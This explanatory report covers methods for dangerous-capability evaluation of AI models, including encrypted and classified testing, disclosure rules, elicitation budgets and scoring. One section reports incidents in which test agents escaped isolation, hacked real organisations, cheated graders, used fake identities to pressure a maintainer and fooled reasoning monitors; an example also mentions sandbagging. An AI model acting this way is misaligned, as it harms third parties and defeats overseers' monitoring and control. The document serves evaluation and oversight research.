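Newer methods are designed to hide both the questions from the developer and the model from the evaluator. In 2024, the non-profit OpenMined tried this with AISI and Anthropic, but only with GPT-2, an old public model, and five test questions. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposed running whole audits in secure hardware and posting the results to a public registry, where users could check that they were using the model that had passed.

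Trask and colleagues ran the first such test on a private model and a private benchmark, which they announced in November 2026. One party rents a computer whose chips encrypt everything in memory, so the cloud company can't read it. The chip produces a signed hash of all the software on the machine, and each party checks it against the software it expects. The developer then uploads its model and the evaluator uploads its questions. Nothing runs until both have approved the code, and the machine releases only the agreed results.

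One encrypted evaluation tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on questions that no model had processed before. The questions came from AILuminate, a benchmark by the industry consortium MLCommons, and covered chemical, biological and nuclear hazards, among other topics. Staff at AVERI, an independent evaluation institute, graded the answers. Encryption added less than 5% to the computing cost. Legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computing.

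The pilot still relied heavily on trust. The method assumes that the cloud company won't collude with the chip maker against a user, but in the pilot Google was both the cloud company and the model's owner. Google's services also signed and verified the report on the software. Part of the code that ran the model was proprietary, so nobody outside Google could inspect all of it, and AVERI accepted this. The arrangement made accidental leaks much less likely, but it would provide less assurance against a developer determined to copy the questions.

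The hardware doesn't make the questions any less dangerous to the people who write and grade them. It worked with one small model on one graphics processor, but the largest models need many machines at once. Trask and colleagues list supporting this as the next step.

A zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it, could deal with false reporting. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a developer could use one to prove that a particular private model got a stated result on a test. Bricman considered the same idea in 2023 but thought the tools were at an early stage.

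### Classified tests

Governments can't share some realistic test questions with outsiders because the questions contain secret facts. AISI notes that detailed work on threat models often needs highly sensitive information about paths to harm and the people who might follow them. A company can't write a good answer key for questions about nuclear weapons without the government's help.

Anthropic began working with the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, in April 2024. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that NNSA experts were testing Claude 3 Sonnet and would test Claude 3.5 Sonnet next. Anthropic believed it was the first time anyone had used a leading model in a top secret environment. The experts could compare Claude's answers with classified knowledge, but they couldn't share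 that knowledge with the company.

After a year of this, the NNSA wrote a list of signs that a conversation might be about building a weapon, and kept it at a classification level that it could share with Anthropic. Anthropic says it used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into harmless and concerning. The two sides then had to check the classifier without exchanging secrets or real users' conversations. Anthropic used NNSA examples to generate hundreds of artificial prompts, and the NNSA confirmed that the classifier's scores matched the correct labels.

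The classifier caught 94.8% of the prompts about weapons and raised no false alarms. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported the result as 96% accuracy, which also counts the harmless prompts. Both figures measure the classifier, and the announcement doesn't give a score for how much Claude itself knew about weapons. An outsider could learn that the government had tested the model for a year, but not what severity level the results would support.

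The artificial prompts were also less messy than real conversations, and testing on them missed a problem that appeared within months of use. When Anthropic applied it to real conversations, the classifier wrongly flagged some about news from the Middle East. A second program, which reviewed several flagged conversations together, identified these as harmless. Other proxies probably have similar gaps.

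Classified tests need cleared staff and approved computers, and both are scarce. According to FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission*, the NNSA has authorised its first cloud environment for secret and restricted data. The environment is for a government science programme, not for testing models, but classified tests of large models would need similar facilities.

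### One threshold, three tests

Suppose a builder wants to test a model against this threshold: "The model can get a person with a biology degree past the hardest step in making agent X." The builder commissions three sets of 200 questions. The public set is about a harmless organism, Y, that needs similar handling. The private set is about troubleshooting the hardest step, without details that would identify X. Government scientists write the classified set about X itself.

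| | Public proxy | Private set | Classified set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realism | Low; Y may be easier to work with than X | Medium; the right step, but not the full task | High; includes problems that only government scientists know about |
| Leakage | Certain, but does little harm | Possible at every use; may help attackers and spoils the test | Least likely, but does the most harm |
| Reproducibility | Anyone can repeat it | The builder and approved partners can repeat it | Only cleared staff can repeat it, on approved computers |
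| Who can check the result | Anyone | Reviewers who sign a confidentiality agreement | Cleared officials |

No set is best on every measure, but the builder can use the classified set sparingly to interpret scores on the other two. In this hypothetical case, the builder runs three older models on all three sets.

| Model | Public proxy | Private set | Classified set |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 35% | 10% |
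| B | 65% | 45% | 20% |
| C | 80% | 60% | 45% |

The government scientists judge that a model crosses the threshold at 30% on the classified set, which is between B's and C's scores. The builder could then send a new model for classified testing if it scores above 60% on the public set or above 40% on the private one. Both cutoffs are below B's scores to allow for error.

Model D scores 85% on the public set and 35% on the private one. The rule sends it for classified testing, but this is probably a false alarm, since D may have seen the public questions in training. Model E scores 30% on the public set and 60% on the private one. Chance moves a score on 200 questions by about 7 points either way, so it can't explain a 30-point gap. E may have refused to answer many of the public questions, or its developer may have trained it to fail them. A builder with only the public set would have cleared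 E, even though it did as well as C on the private questions.

Three models are too few for a reliable calibration, and the relationship could change with the next generation. The builder should therefore also occasionally send a low-scoring model for classified testing. If one crosses the threshold there, the marks are wrong.

### What to publish

Li and colleagues published WMDP partly because they thought private tests were holding back research. Those tests covered only a few specific routes to harm, and outsiders couldn't build on them. With open questions, a university or a small company can test a model without a government contact, and critics can find mistakes in the answer key. Openness also matters for trust. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to accepting high-stakes AI outputs entirely on "institutional faith", and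 people must take a severity level largely on faith if only its author can check it.

The main argument for keeping test content secret is that it can't be withdrawn once published, whereas withheld material can still be released later. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), which describes tests of how easily people can get round a model's safeguards, adds that releasing exact prompts makes misuse easier. It also makes the benchmark worse, because nobody can be sure that later models haven't trained on them.

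A builder can address most of the arguments for both openness and secrecy by publishing a test's method and results and restricting access to its questions and answers. *BioDisclose* (2026), a benchmark of how much dangerous biomedical detail models give away, takes this approach. Its release plan makes public the list of risks, the scoring guide, the analysis code, the overall results, and descriptions of its 24 scenarios, with placeholders for restricted names, quantities and procedures. Access to other material is restricted.

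The quality of the questions is still disputed, and nobody can judge it without reading them. Outside reviewers therefore need more access than the public. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes three levels of disclosure to outside evaluators: minimal, substantial and comprehensive. Seeing a company's internal tests and results helps evaluators verify its safety claims, but it also creates more opportunities for a leak.

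A workable rule is to publish a detail if it would help an attacker no more than a quick search of public sources, and to share everything else with the smallest group that can still check it. The overall result is an exception, because the public needs it even though it may help an attacker choose a model. For a graded battery, the rule might apply as follows.

| Detail | Who should see it | Reason |
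|---|---|---|
| Type of threat, definition of the level, number and format of questions, scoring method, pass mark | Everyone, before testing | Outsiders can see whether the builder later moves the pass mark |
| Overall score, margin of error and severity level | Everyone, once the safeguards for that level are in place | Shows what the model is, but not how to misuse it |
| Example questions | Everyone, if they come from a proxy and contain no sensitive details | Readers can judge the style and difficulty |
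| Scores for each step or topic | The developer and outside reviewers | Attackers could see where the model would help most |
| Full set of questions | The people who run the test and outside reviewers | Protects against idea and attention hazards, and against contamination |
| Answer key and transcripts | Graders and the few reviewers who need them, with clearance where the law requires it | These contain the most usable detail |

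Delaying the overall score until the safeguards are ready works for a model that stays on the developer's computers. If people can download the model, the developer needs the result, and an outside review of it, before release, because it can't add safeguards to their copies later.

The rule also needs a review date, because the amount of public information changes. If a textbook later covers the subject of a private question, the builder can release the question as an example. A question dropped from the battery because every new model answers it correctly may still need to stay private, since the answer may be hard for a person to find without a model.

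## Running the tests

Two laboratories could test the same model on the same practice network and still report different severity levels, because the score also depends on how each laboratory runs the test. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives an illustration in which a model that succeeds in 5% of attempts with a budget of 2 million tokens might succeed in 30% with 50 million. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and testers use them to measure how much work a model may do on a task. If the threshold for a severity level is 25%, this model would reach it only with the larger budget.

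### The settings to fix

The name of a model isn't enough to identify it, since AISI got different results from two versions of Mythos Preview.

"Safeguards off" is ambiguous because developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests and usually also add filters that block whatever gets past the training. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reviews hacking tests in which the filters were off but the safety training was still in place. Anthropic sometimes tests "helpful-only" versions without that training. A model that still has it may fail a test because it refused, rather than because it lacks the ability.

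Tools and prompts matter because an agent works through software that passes its commands to a computer and summarises earlier work when the model's context window is full. OpenAI found that switching to the software and standing instructions used in ChatGPT could make a model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during a hacking test. This result concerns propensity, so it doesn't show that the model had become less able. But a laboratory that used ChatGPT's setup for a capability test might see far fewer attacks and conclude that the model couldn't carry them out.

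The number of attempts affects what a laboratory can claim. A model that succeeds in 30% of attempts has a 97% chance of at least one success in ten (1 − 0.7¹⁰), so one laboratory could truthfully report "30%" and another "the model can take over the network" about the same model. Ruling out an ability takes more attempts than demonstrating it. After ten straight failures, the true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence, and it takes 59 straight failures to bring that limit below 5%. Under the 2024 protocol from METR, formerly ARC Evals, a laboratory keeps repeating the tasks until it is 95% confident that the score is below the threshold, with a correction for checking the results along the way. If it doesn't reach that confidence, it has to treat the model as above the threshold.

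Finally, a laboratory has to set a computing budget and a time limit. Benchmarks express these limits in different units, which makes them hard to compare. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* estimates that the 3.3-hour limit on TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, is equivalent to about 7.3 million tokens. Faster servers would process more tokens in the same time, so laboratories should report both hours and tokens.

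The same study, led by AISI researchers, measured how much scores change by running six OpenAI and Anthropic models on five benchmarks, with five attempts at each task under each feedback rule.

| Test | What changed | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many subjects) | Budget raised from 64,000 to 5 million tokens | +11.9 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Many answers allowed instead of one, without feedback | +9.3 points |
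| Humanity's Last Exam | Many answers allowed instead of one, and the model learns whether each is right | +25.2 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | Budget raised from 1 million to 10 million tokens | +11.7 points |
| TerminalBench | Budget raised from 7.3 million to 10 million tokens | +1.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | Budget raised from 16,000 to 10 million tokens | +0.3 points |

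The gains overlap, so they can't be added together. The FrontierMath figure is also rough because it comes from only 12 problems and varied greatly between models.

Testers should choose a feedback rule that fits the threat model. A hacker usually sees at once whether an attack has worked, so testers can reasonably give the model the same feedback in a hacking test. A novice growing cells may wait days to find out, so a biology test that corrected every wrong answer immediately would overstate how much the model helps a novice. Scoring a model by its best answer can also overstate its help. On the medical questions, models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one, and a user who couldn't tell the difference would be left with the worse one.

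### Elicitation

Elicitation is the effort testers make to draw out a model's best performance. A test gives only a lower bound on a model's ability, so weak elicitation can place the model at too low a level. A developer that tests its own model therefore has a conflict of interest, because a lower level requires fewer safeguards.

AISI has listed five methods for drawing out what a model can do: rewording the instructions, adjusting settings such as how varied the model's output is, training the model further on similar tasks, getting round its safeguards, and building software that gives it tools. Raising the computing budget is simpler than any of these and can matter a great deal. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that with a budget of 2.5 million tokens, the best models succeed 80% of the time on hacking tasks that take a human expert about 2 hours, and that raising the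 budget to 50 million tokens extends this to tasks that take about 14 hours.

Long tasks need the most tokens. AISI estimates that a model uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour's work, and billions on a week's. No model it tested finished its simulated company network with a budget below 30 million tokens. In a graded battery, the hardest tests are often the longest, so a low token cap most weakens the tests that separate the top levels. A dangerous model and a fairly harmless one could then both get full marks on the short tasks and zero on the long ones.

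AISI keeps a 2.5-million-token cap on one series of tests so that it can compare models over time. A builder can run each test twice, once with this cap to track the trend and once with a much higher cap to set the model's capability level.

It is less clear how high the second cap should be. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds that gains diminish and eventually level off for models from every period it examined. On AISI's hacking tasks, however, all ten models were still improving when they reached the 50-million-token cap. Testers can only find the plateau by raising the budget until the score stops rising, and they have to repeat this for each generation because newer models usually make better use of extra tokens.

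Cost is a weak reason to stop runs early on tasks like these. Runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost AISI about $10 on average and never more than $60. At the average price, five attempts at each of 71 hacking tasks would cost about $3,600. Further gains quickly become more expensive, since each doubling of the token budget adds roughly the same number of points.

Irregular proposes looking at cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Suppose a test makes 50 attempts at each of three budgets, and 1 succeeds at $2 per attempt, 10 at $10 and 12 at $50. A success then costs $100, $50 and $208. The middle budget is the best value and probably what a small gang would choose. A state wouldn't mind paying $208, so a test for a threat involving states should use the largest budget.

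Elicitation can also inflate a score if testers adjust their prompts and tools on the tasks they later use for the test. AISI and METR therefore both keep separate practice tasks. Under METR's protocol, elicitation is sufficient when another team couldn't quickly and predictably improve the result. The protocol also calls for someone to read the record of each attempt that fell short, in case a broken tool was the cause.

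### Safety margins and repeat tests

Even good elicitation measures only what people can get out of a model today. Six months after release, users may have cheaper computing and better software for running agents. METR's protocol therefore adjusts the measured score for improvements that people could plausibly make before the next test, and compares the adjusted score with the threshold.

A developer can estimate the margin by running an old model with new tools. Suppose last year's model took over the hospital developer's practice network in 8% of attempts when it was new, and does so in 16% with this year's tools. The new model succeeds in 15%. If its success rate also doubles, it will reach 30%, so the developer should treat it as already over a 25% threshold.

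A margin based on an old model may be too small, because newer models seem to gain more from a larger token budget. When AISI raised the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the length of task that one recent model could handle rose about sixfold, from 40 minutes to 4 hours. For the current best models, it rose about sevenfold. The difference is modest and the estimates are rough, but AISI found the same general pattern across several kinds of task.

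Margins also become unreliable over time, so developers have to repeat the tests. The table lists occasions for retesting that AISI and METR have suggested, with a rough choice of tests for each.

| When to test | Why | What to run |
|---|---|---|
| During training, when the model passes its predecessor on general benchmarks | Dangerous abilities may appear before training ends | Cheap automated tests |
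| Before employees use it | Agents inside a company may have access to its systems and fewer filters | Agent tasks and tests of propensity |
| Before release | Many more people will try to misuse it | The full battery |
| After new tools, fine-tuning or a longer working memory | The same model can now do more | The tests that the change could affect |
| After someone outside the company publishes a better way to run agents | Users can get more out of a model that hasn't changed | A sample of the hardest tests |

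For models that people can download, METR's protocol asks developers to allow for later fine-tuning in the margin.

Tests that began just before release would have missed the most serious incident of 2026, which mainly involved a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The agents' unauthorised behaviour began during training.

### Tests that reached real organisations

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws. The models had fewer safeguards than released ones, and the test environment was supposed to keep them off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents got online anyway, exchanged messages and, from 11 July, broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for solutions to the test. They obtained some private data. OpenAI's security alarm went off on 19 July, three days after Hugging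 Face had disclosed a break-in, and OpenAI connected the two events the next day.

The test was partly to blame for the agents' attack on Hugging Face. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other were among those 198. Most agents had already got the right answer by cheating, but had read online that the grader also checked the method. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't, so the attack couldn't have improved their scores.

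Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed several earlier signs. One of its teams had noticed forbidden messages and internet access in late May, but the people who dealt with a related outage in early July didn't understand their significance. METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, published a 91-page independent analysis. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, so their analysis gives much less detail on why nobody acted on the signs in May.

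OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. In six of them, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The models had been told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which built the tests, had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's data. In another, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems.

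Anthropic at first judged these incidents to be closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. In a later assessment, it withdrew that judgement and disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, which its first search had missed. It also concluded that Mythos 5 had disregarded strong evidence that it was on the real internet. A third model had stopped its attack once it recognised a real target, but when Anthropic reran that model from points in the same record, it usually continued the attack.

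A letter from the office of US Representative Casar criticised Anthropic for taking about three months to discover an incident from April. The January incident went unnoticed for about seven months.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. AISI had given the models internet access to download tools, so they didn't have to escape, and it had switched off the developers' cyber filters. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. It noticed the activity on 28 July, three days after it began, and shut down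 all the runs within an hour.

The 8% rate (10 of 122) is a poor guide to how often such behaviour would occur elsewhere. Some agents found and used accounts and instructions that an earlier agent had left online, so the runs weren't independent. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task within the rules.

### What evaluators changed

All three organisations had given agents very hard or faulty tasks, and none had live monitoring that could stop a run in time. AISI now requires testers to justify any internet access, checks that the intended solution works, and is introducing monitoring that can block actions during a test.

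Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the conditions the company set for restarting outside cyber tests of its unreleased models, which it had paused. Tests are offline by default, and partners must verify this before each one. Partners also have the model try to escape under close supervision, and instruct it to stop and report if it succeeds. Prompts must give limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment, which may turn out to be false.

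OpenAI strengthened its isolation and now monitors the written reasoning of models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever they use tools in training or evaluation. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

OpenAI estimates that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The estimate may be generous, because OpenAI had improved its monitors with the incident in mind. Anthropic found that monitors which read a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because they too accepted the model's argument that it was in a simulation. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block actions before they happen, reliably caught such behaviour in tests. Laboratories should therefore monitor agents' actions as well as the text they write.

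### Realism and isolation

Isolation makes tests safer but can make a model look weaker than it is. An offline agent may fail because it lacks a common tool that a real attacker would download. Instructions to stay within limits have a similar effect, since a criminal wouldn't give them. If a monitor ends an attempt, nobody knows whether it would have succeeded. A laboratory that counted stopped attempts as failures would underestimate the most aggressive models, so it should report stopped attempts separately.

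Isolation can make a test of what a single agent can do more accurate as well as safer. With an open connection, an agent might look up the answer, which doesn't show that it can do the task. Agents might also share discoveries, which turns many separate attempts into one joint attempt.

The hospital developer could run every attempt offline, with local copies of the tools that an attacker would normally download. It would then read the failed attempts. If agents often failed because they lacked something on the internet, the developer could add it to the local copies, or repeat a few attempts with a restricted connection and a person watching. The developer would still miss some abilities, such as finding a useful but obscure website, so it should increase its safety margin.

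Changes in test conditions make new scores hard to compare with old ones. A model tested with internet access in June may score higher than a more capable model tested offline in October. The simplest remedy is to retest an older model under the new conditions.

### A record that another laboratory could repeat

The examples in this checklist are for an invented test of the hospital developer's undefended network.

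| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version of 3 November, with no later fine-tuning |
| Safeguards | Filters off; training to refuse requests still in place |
| Test | Network version 2, with a list of the software and defences running |
| Proof that the task is solvable | A security engineer completed it by the intended route on 20 October |
| Prompt | Full text, including limits on what the agent may attack |
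| Tools | Names and versions, and how the software summarises earlier work |
| Attempts | 60 separate attempts, with no shared files or messages |
| Feedback and scoring | The agent sees whether a command worked; only a complete takeover counts |
| Computing budget | 100 million tokens per attempt, including reasoning, with success rates also given at 2.5, 10 and 50 million |
| Time limit | 72 hours per attempt; no attempt reached it |
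| Elicitation | Two engineers spent three weeks on 15 practice tasks that aren't in the battery |
| Containment | Offline, with local copies of common tools; checked before each batch |
| Monitoring | A program watched actions, reasoning and network traffic, and could end an attempt |
| Results | 9 successes, 49 failures and 2 attempts that the monitor stopped, with the cost of each |
| Discarded attempts | 3, all after a server failure, and not among the 60 |
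| Safety margin | Success rate doubled, based on last year's model with this year's tools |
| Next test | In six months, or sooner after fine-tuning or a new tool |

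## Turning scores into a level

The hospital developer's record shows 9 takeovers in 60 attempts on one practice network. A severity level has to reflect that result and every other result in the battery, including tests the model nearly always passes and tests it has never passed. The developer should write down the rule for combining the results into a level before seeing any scores, because the same results can support very different levels.

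### Capability curves

Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* (2025) describes a simple method. Testers group their tests by difficulty, run each test several times, and plot the success rate at each difficulty. The curve usually falls from near 100% on the easiest tests to near zero on the hardest. The testers choose a success rate in advance, such as 10%, and the model's capability level is the difficulty at which the curve falls to that rate.

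Suppose a model gets these results:

| Difficulty | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 95% | 80% | 40% | 12% | 2% |

With a cut-off of 10%, the rate crosses the cut-off between difficulties 4 and 5, where it falls from 12% to 2%. Assuming a straight line between those points, the capability level is 4 + 2/10 = 4.2. With a cut-off of 50%, the rate crosses between difficulties 2 and 3, where it falls from 80% to 40%, so the level is 2 + 30/40 = 2.75. Irregular concedes that a single number loses detail, but argues that decision-makers often need one.

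For a catastrophic threat, the lower cut-off is usually the better choice because attackers can try again. If attempts are independent and nobody stops the gang, one that succeeds in 10% of attempts has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts and a 90% chance in 22. A cut-off of 50% makes more sense when a single failure would end the attack, for example by getting the gang arrested.

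The curve can cross 10% more than once. If the success rates at difficulties 1 to 5 were 95, 80, 8, 30 and 2%, it would cross at about 3.0, 3.1 and 4.7. A cautious developer would use the last crossing and check whether the tests at difficulty 3 were faulty or had the wrong difficulty rating. If the model scored above 10% even at difficulty 5, the developer could conclude only that its capability level was above the range the battery can measure.

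A capability level is a point on a scale of difficulty, not severity. Irregular relies on separate threat modelling to establish which capability levels are worrying, and for whom.

### Item response theory

Exam boards have a statistical version of the capability curve, called item response theory, which they use to compare candidates who sat different papers. In its common two-parameter form, the chance that a model passes a test is:

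P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the test's difficulty on the same scale, and a is how sharply the test separates stronger models from weaker ones. When ability equals difficulty, the model has a 50% chance of success.

With θ = 2.77 and a = 1.7, the formula gives success rates of 95, 79, 40, 11 and 2% at difficulties 1 to 5, very close to the invented results above. The success rate crosses 50% at difficulty θ and 10% at θ + ln(9)/a, or about 4.1. This is slightly below the 4.2 from the straight line because the curve is fitted to all five results and the line to only two.

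The main advantage is that the builder can estimate each test's difficulty from how models perform on it, without relying entirely on an expert's rating. The estimates also expose bad tests. If weak models pass a test more often than strong ones, the estimate of a is negative, and someone should look for an error in the answer key. Because all the tests share one scale, a builder can replace a saturated test and still compare new models with old ones, as long as some models have taken both the old test and its replacement.

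The theory assumes that one ability explains all the results. This is a poor assumption for a battery that mixes biology with hacking, and may be poor even within hacking, so the builder should estimate a separate θ for each skill. The method also needs many test-takers. A developer with results from five models can't reliably estimate the difficulty and sharpness of 50 tests.

### What a few runs can show

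The success rates on a curve are estimates, and those near the low cut-off are the hardest to measure precisely. If a model fails n times in a row, the highest plausible true success rate, using a one-sided 95% bound, is the value of p for which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

| Failures in a row | Highest plausible success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives nearly the same answer for the longer series. With a 10% cut-off, ten failures at difficulty 5 therefore don't show that the model's capability level is below 5, because the developer would need 29 failures.

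A few successes leave just as much doubt about a model's true success rate. An earlier version of Mythos Preview finished AISI's simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version finished it in 6 of 10. The 95% intervals for their true success rates are 7 to 65% and 26 to 88%. Overlapping intervals don't prove that the versions are equally good, but a direct comparison is also inconclusive. If they were equally good and had nine successes between them, chance alone would produce a gap of three or more about 37% of the time. If their true success rates were 30% and 60%, testers would need about 42 attempts with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

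The hospital developer's 9 successes in 60 attempts give a rate of 15%, with an interval from about 7 to 27%. With the safety margin, which doubles the rate, the range is 14 to 53%, so the model may or may not reach the 25% threshold for level 3.

More runs of the same tests won't remove all of this doubt. Suppose the battery has three tests at difficulty 4, and the model always passes one and always fails the other two. After 300 runs, the developer will know precisely that the success rate on these three tests is 33%, but three other tests of the same difficulty might have given 0% or 100%. To learn how the model would do on attacks of that difficulty in general, the developer needs more tests.

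### Combining different abilities

Most attacks require several abilities. Suppose an attack on the hospital requires at least level 3 in getting in and in spreading between machines, and at least level 2 in avoiding detection. The gang can get in through faulty software or by deceiving staff. The table shows how four possible rules would classify two invented models.

| | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
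| Getting in through faulty software | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Getting in by deceiving staff | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| Spreading from machine to machine | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| Avoiding detection | 2.4 | 0.7 |
| Highest result | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| Average | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| Meets every requirement? | No | No |
| Meets any sufficient set? | Yes | No |

A developer who goes by the highest result will rate Q as the more dangerous model, although Q can do almost nothing once it has deceived the staff. This rule suits a battery in which every test represents a complete route to harm, but it produces many false alarms. If each of ten independent tests has a 5% chance of wrongly flagging a harmless model, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The developer could repeat each test that flags the model, using new questions, and count only the flags that recur. That would cut the chance of a false alarm to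 about 2.5%, but a dangerous model would then have two chances to go undetected on each test.

An average can instead understate the danger. P's average is below 3 because it is bad at exploiting faulty software, a skill the gang doesn't need. Averages are also easy to manipulate, since adding a few hard tests of an irrelevant skill lowers the score.

Requiring every step is reasonable when there is only one route. A developer might then multiply the success rates of its steps. Five steps at 70% each give 0.7⁵, or 17%, but this is the chance of completing all five without a single failure. If the attacker can try each step up to three times, the success rate per step rises to 97%, and the chance of completing all five rises to 87%. Multiplying also assumes that the steps are independent, but a model that is good at one of them is probably good at the others.

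*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) argues that this kind of calculation has a deeper problem. Engineers can estimate how often a power grid will fail by combining the failure rates of its generators, lines and breakers, but AI systems don't divide neatly into parts and may find routes that nobody anticipated. The paper therefore recommends estimating likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, instead of as exact probabilities. Where a developer can run the whole attack from start to finish, as AISI does on its practice networks, the result is better evidence than any estimate made by multiplying the probabilities of separate steps.

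Irregular uses the last rule in the table. An attack can usually succeed through several combinations of abilities, each with its own minimum requirements, and a model poses the threat if it meets all the requirements of any one combination. Irregular gives the example of an AI agent that attacks large corporate networks by itself. A model that can only write deceptive messages is irrelevant to this threat, but the danger rises sharply if it also has basic skill at exploiting flaws and moving between machines. This is probably the best rule for a graded battery because it reflects the attacker's actual options. But its accuracy depends on the list of combinations, and a long list brings back the problem of false alarms.

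The same choice arises inside individual tests. In the hacking test ExploitBench, as OpenAI ran it on Astra, each model got five attempts at every flaw and earned full marks for that flaw if any attempt gained full control of the target. A model with a 30% chance of full control per attempt would score at least 83% on average. In SRE-Bench, OpenAI counted a challenge as solved only if the model met all six objectives, so a score of 80% there means something quite different from 80% on ExploitBench.

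### How much doubt to accept

Even with a good rule for combining results, the developer will often be unsure whether a model has reached a threshold. Whether to assign the higher level then depends on how bad each possible error would be.

Let p be the probability that the model has reached the higher level, F the cost of a false alarm, and M the cost of a miss. If the developer assigns the higher level, the expected cost of error is (1 − p)F. If it assigns the lower level, the expected cost is pM. The higher level is the better choice when pM > (1 − p)F, which is the same as:

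p > F / (F + M)

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should assign the higher level whenever the probability that the system belongs there exceeds 1/21, or about 5%.

Most misses won't lead to a catastrophe, so the expected cost of a miss is the cost of a catastrophe multiplied by the added chance of one. Suppose weaker safeguards would raise the chance of a 20-billion-dollar catastrophe by one percentage point. A miss then costs 200 million dollars on average. If unnecessary safeguards would cost 10 million dollars in delays and lost work, a miss costs 20 times as much as a false alarm. False alarms also harm the public. OpenAI warned that its safeguards for Astra could slow or block legitimate work, including work to defend computer systems.

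The value of p depends on the developer's estimate before the test as well as on the score. Suppose 90% of models above the threshold and 20% of those below it would pass a test, and a new model fails. If the developer had put the chance that the model was above the threshold at 10%, the failure lowers it to 1.4%, which justifies the lower level. If the model had beaten its predecessor at almost everything, the developer might have started at 40%. The failure would then lower the chance only to 7.7%, and the developer should assign the higher level. Two honest developers could therefore reach different levels from the same score, so each should publish its starting estimate and the costs it assumed.

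The rule also explains why a developer might apply some safeguards before it finishes testing. A month of tighter security is much less burdensome than a restricted release, so a smaller probability of equally serious harm is enough to justify it.

### OpenAI's decision on Astra

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, based its "cannot rule out" judgment on a few days of preliminary evaluations and on expert assessments, and gave no scores. OpenAI still tightened security immediately, which is the right choice under the cost rule at almost any plausible probability. The final decision came 25 days later.

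OpenAI had many scores for Astra, but they mainly showed that it was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reports that Astra solved 10 of 22 challenges based on software like that in its internal systems, while Sol solved 1. On Irregular's tests of real software and hardware, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and Sol solved 34. OpenAI doesn't say what score on any of these tests would make a model Critical.

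On ExploitBench, which uses 41 known flaws in a browser component, Astra scored 100% even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tested. The test therefore couldn't measure the limit of Astra's ability. OpenAI also suspected that the model had memorized some published flaws during training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, but then recalled a different one and succeeded with that. OpenAI built a new set of 20 recently disclosed flaws, on which Astra again did much better than Sol. Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws during this test.

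OpenAI's experts provided the evidence closest to the definition of Critical. They gave Astra a goal, the source code of a widely used browser, and standard tools. They supervised the work but weren't allowed to offer ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack, but the experts found that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the released browser's protections. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. In a similar test, Astra gained full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

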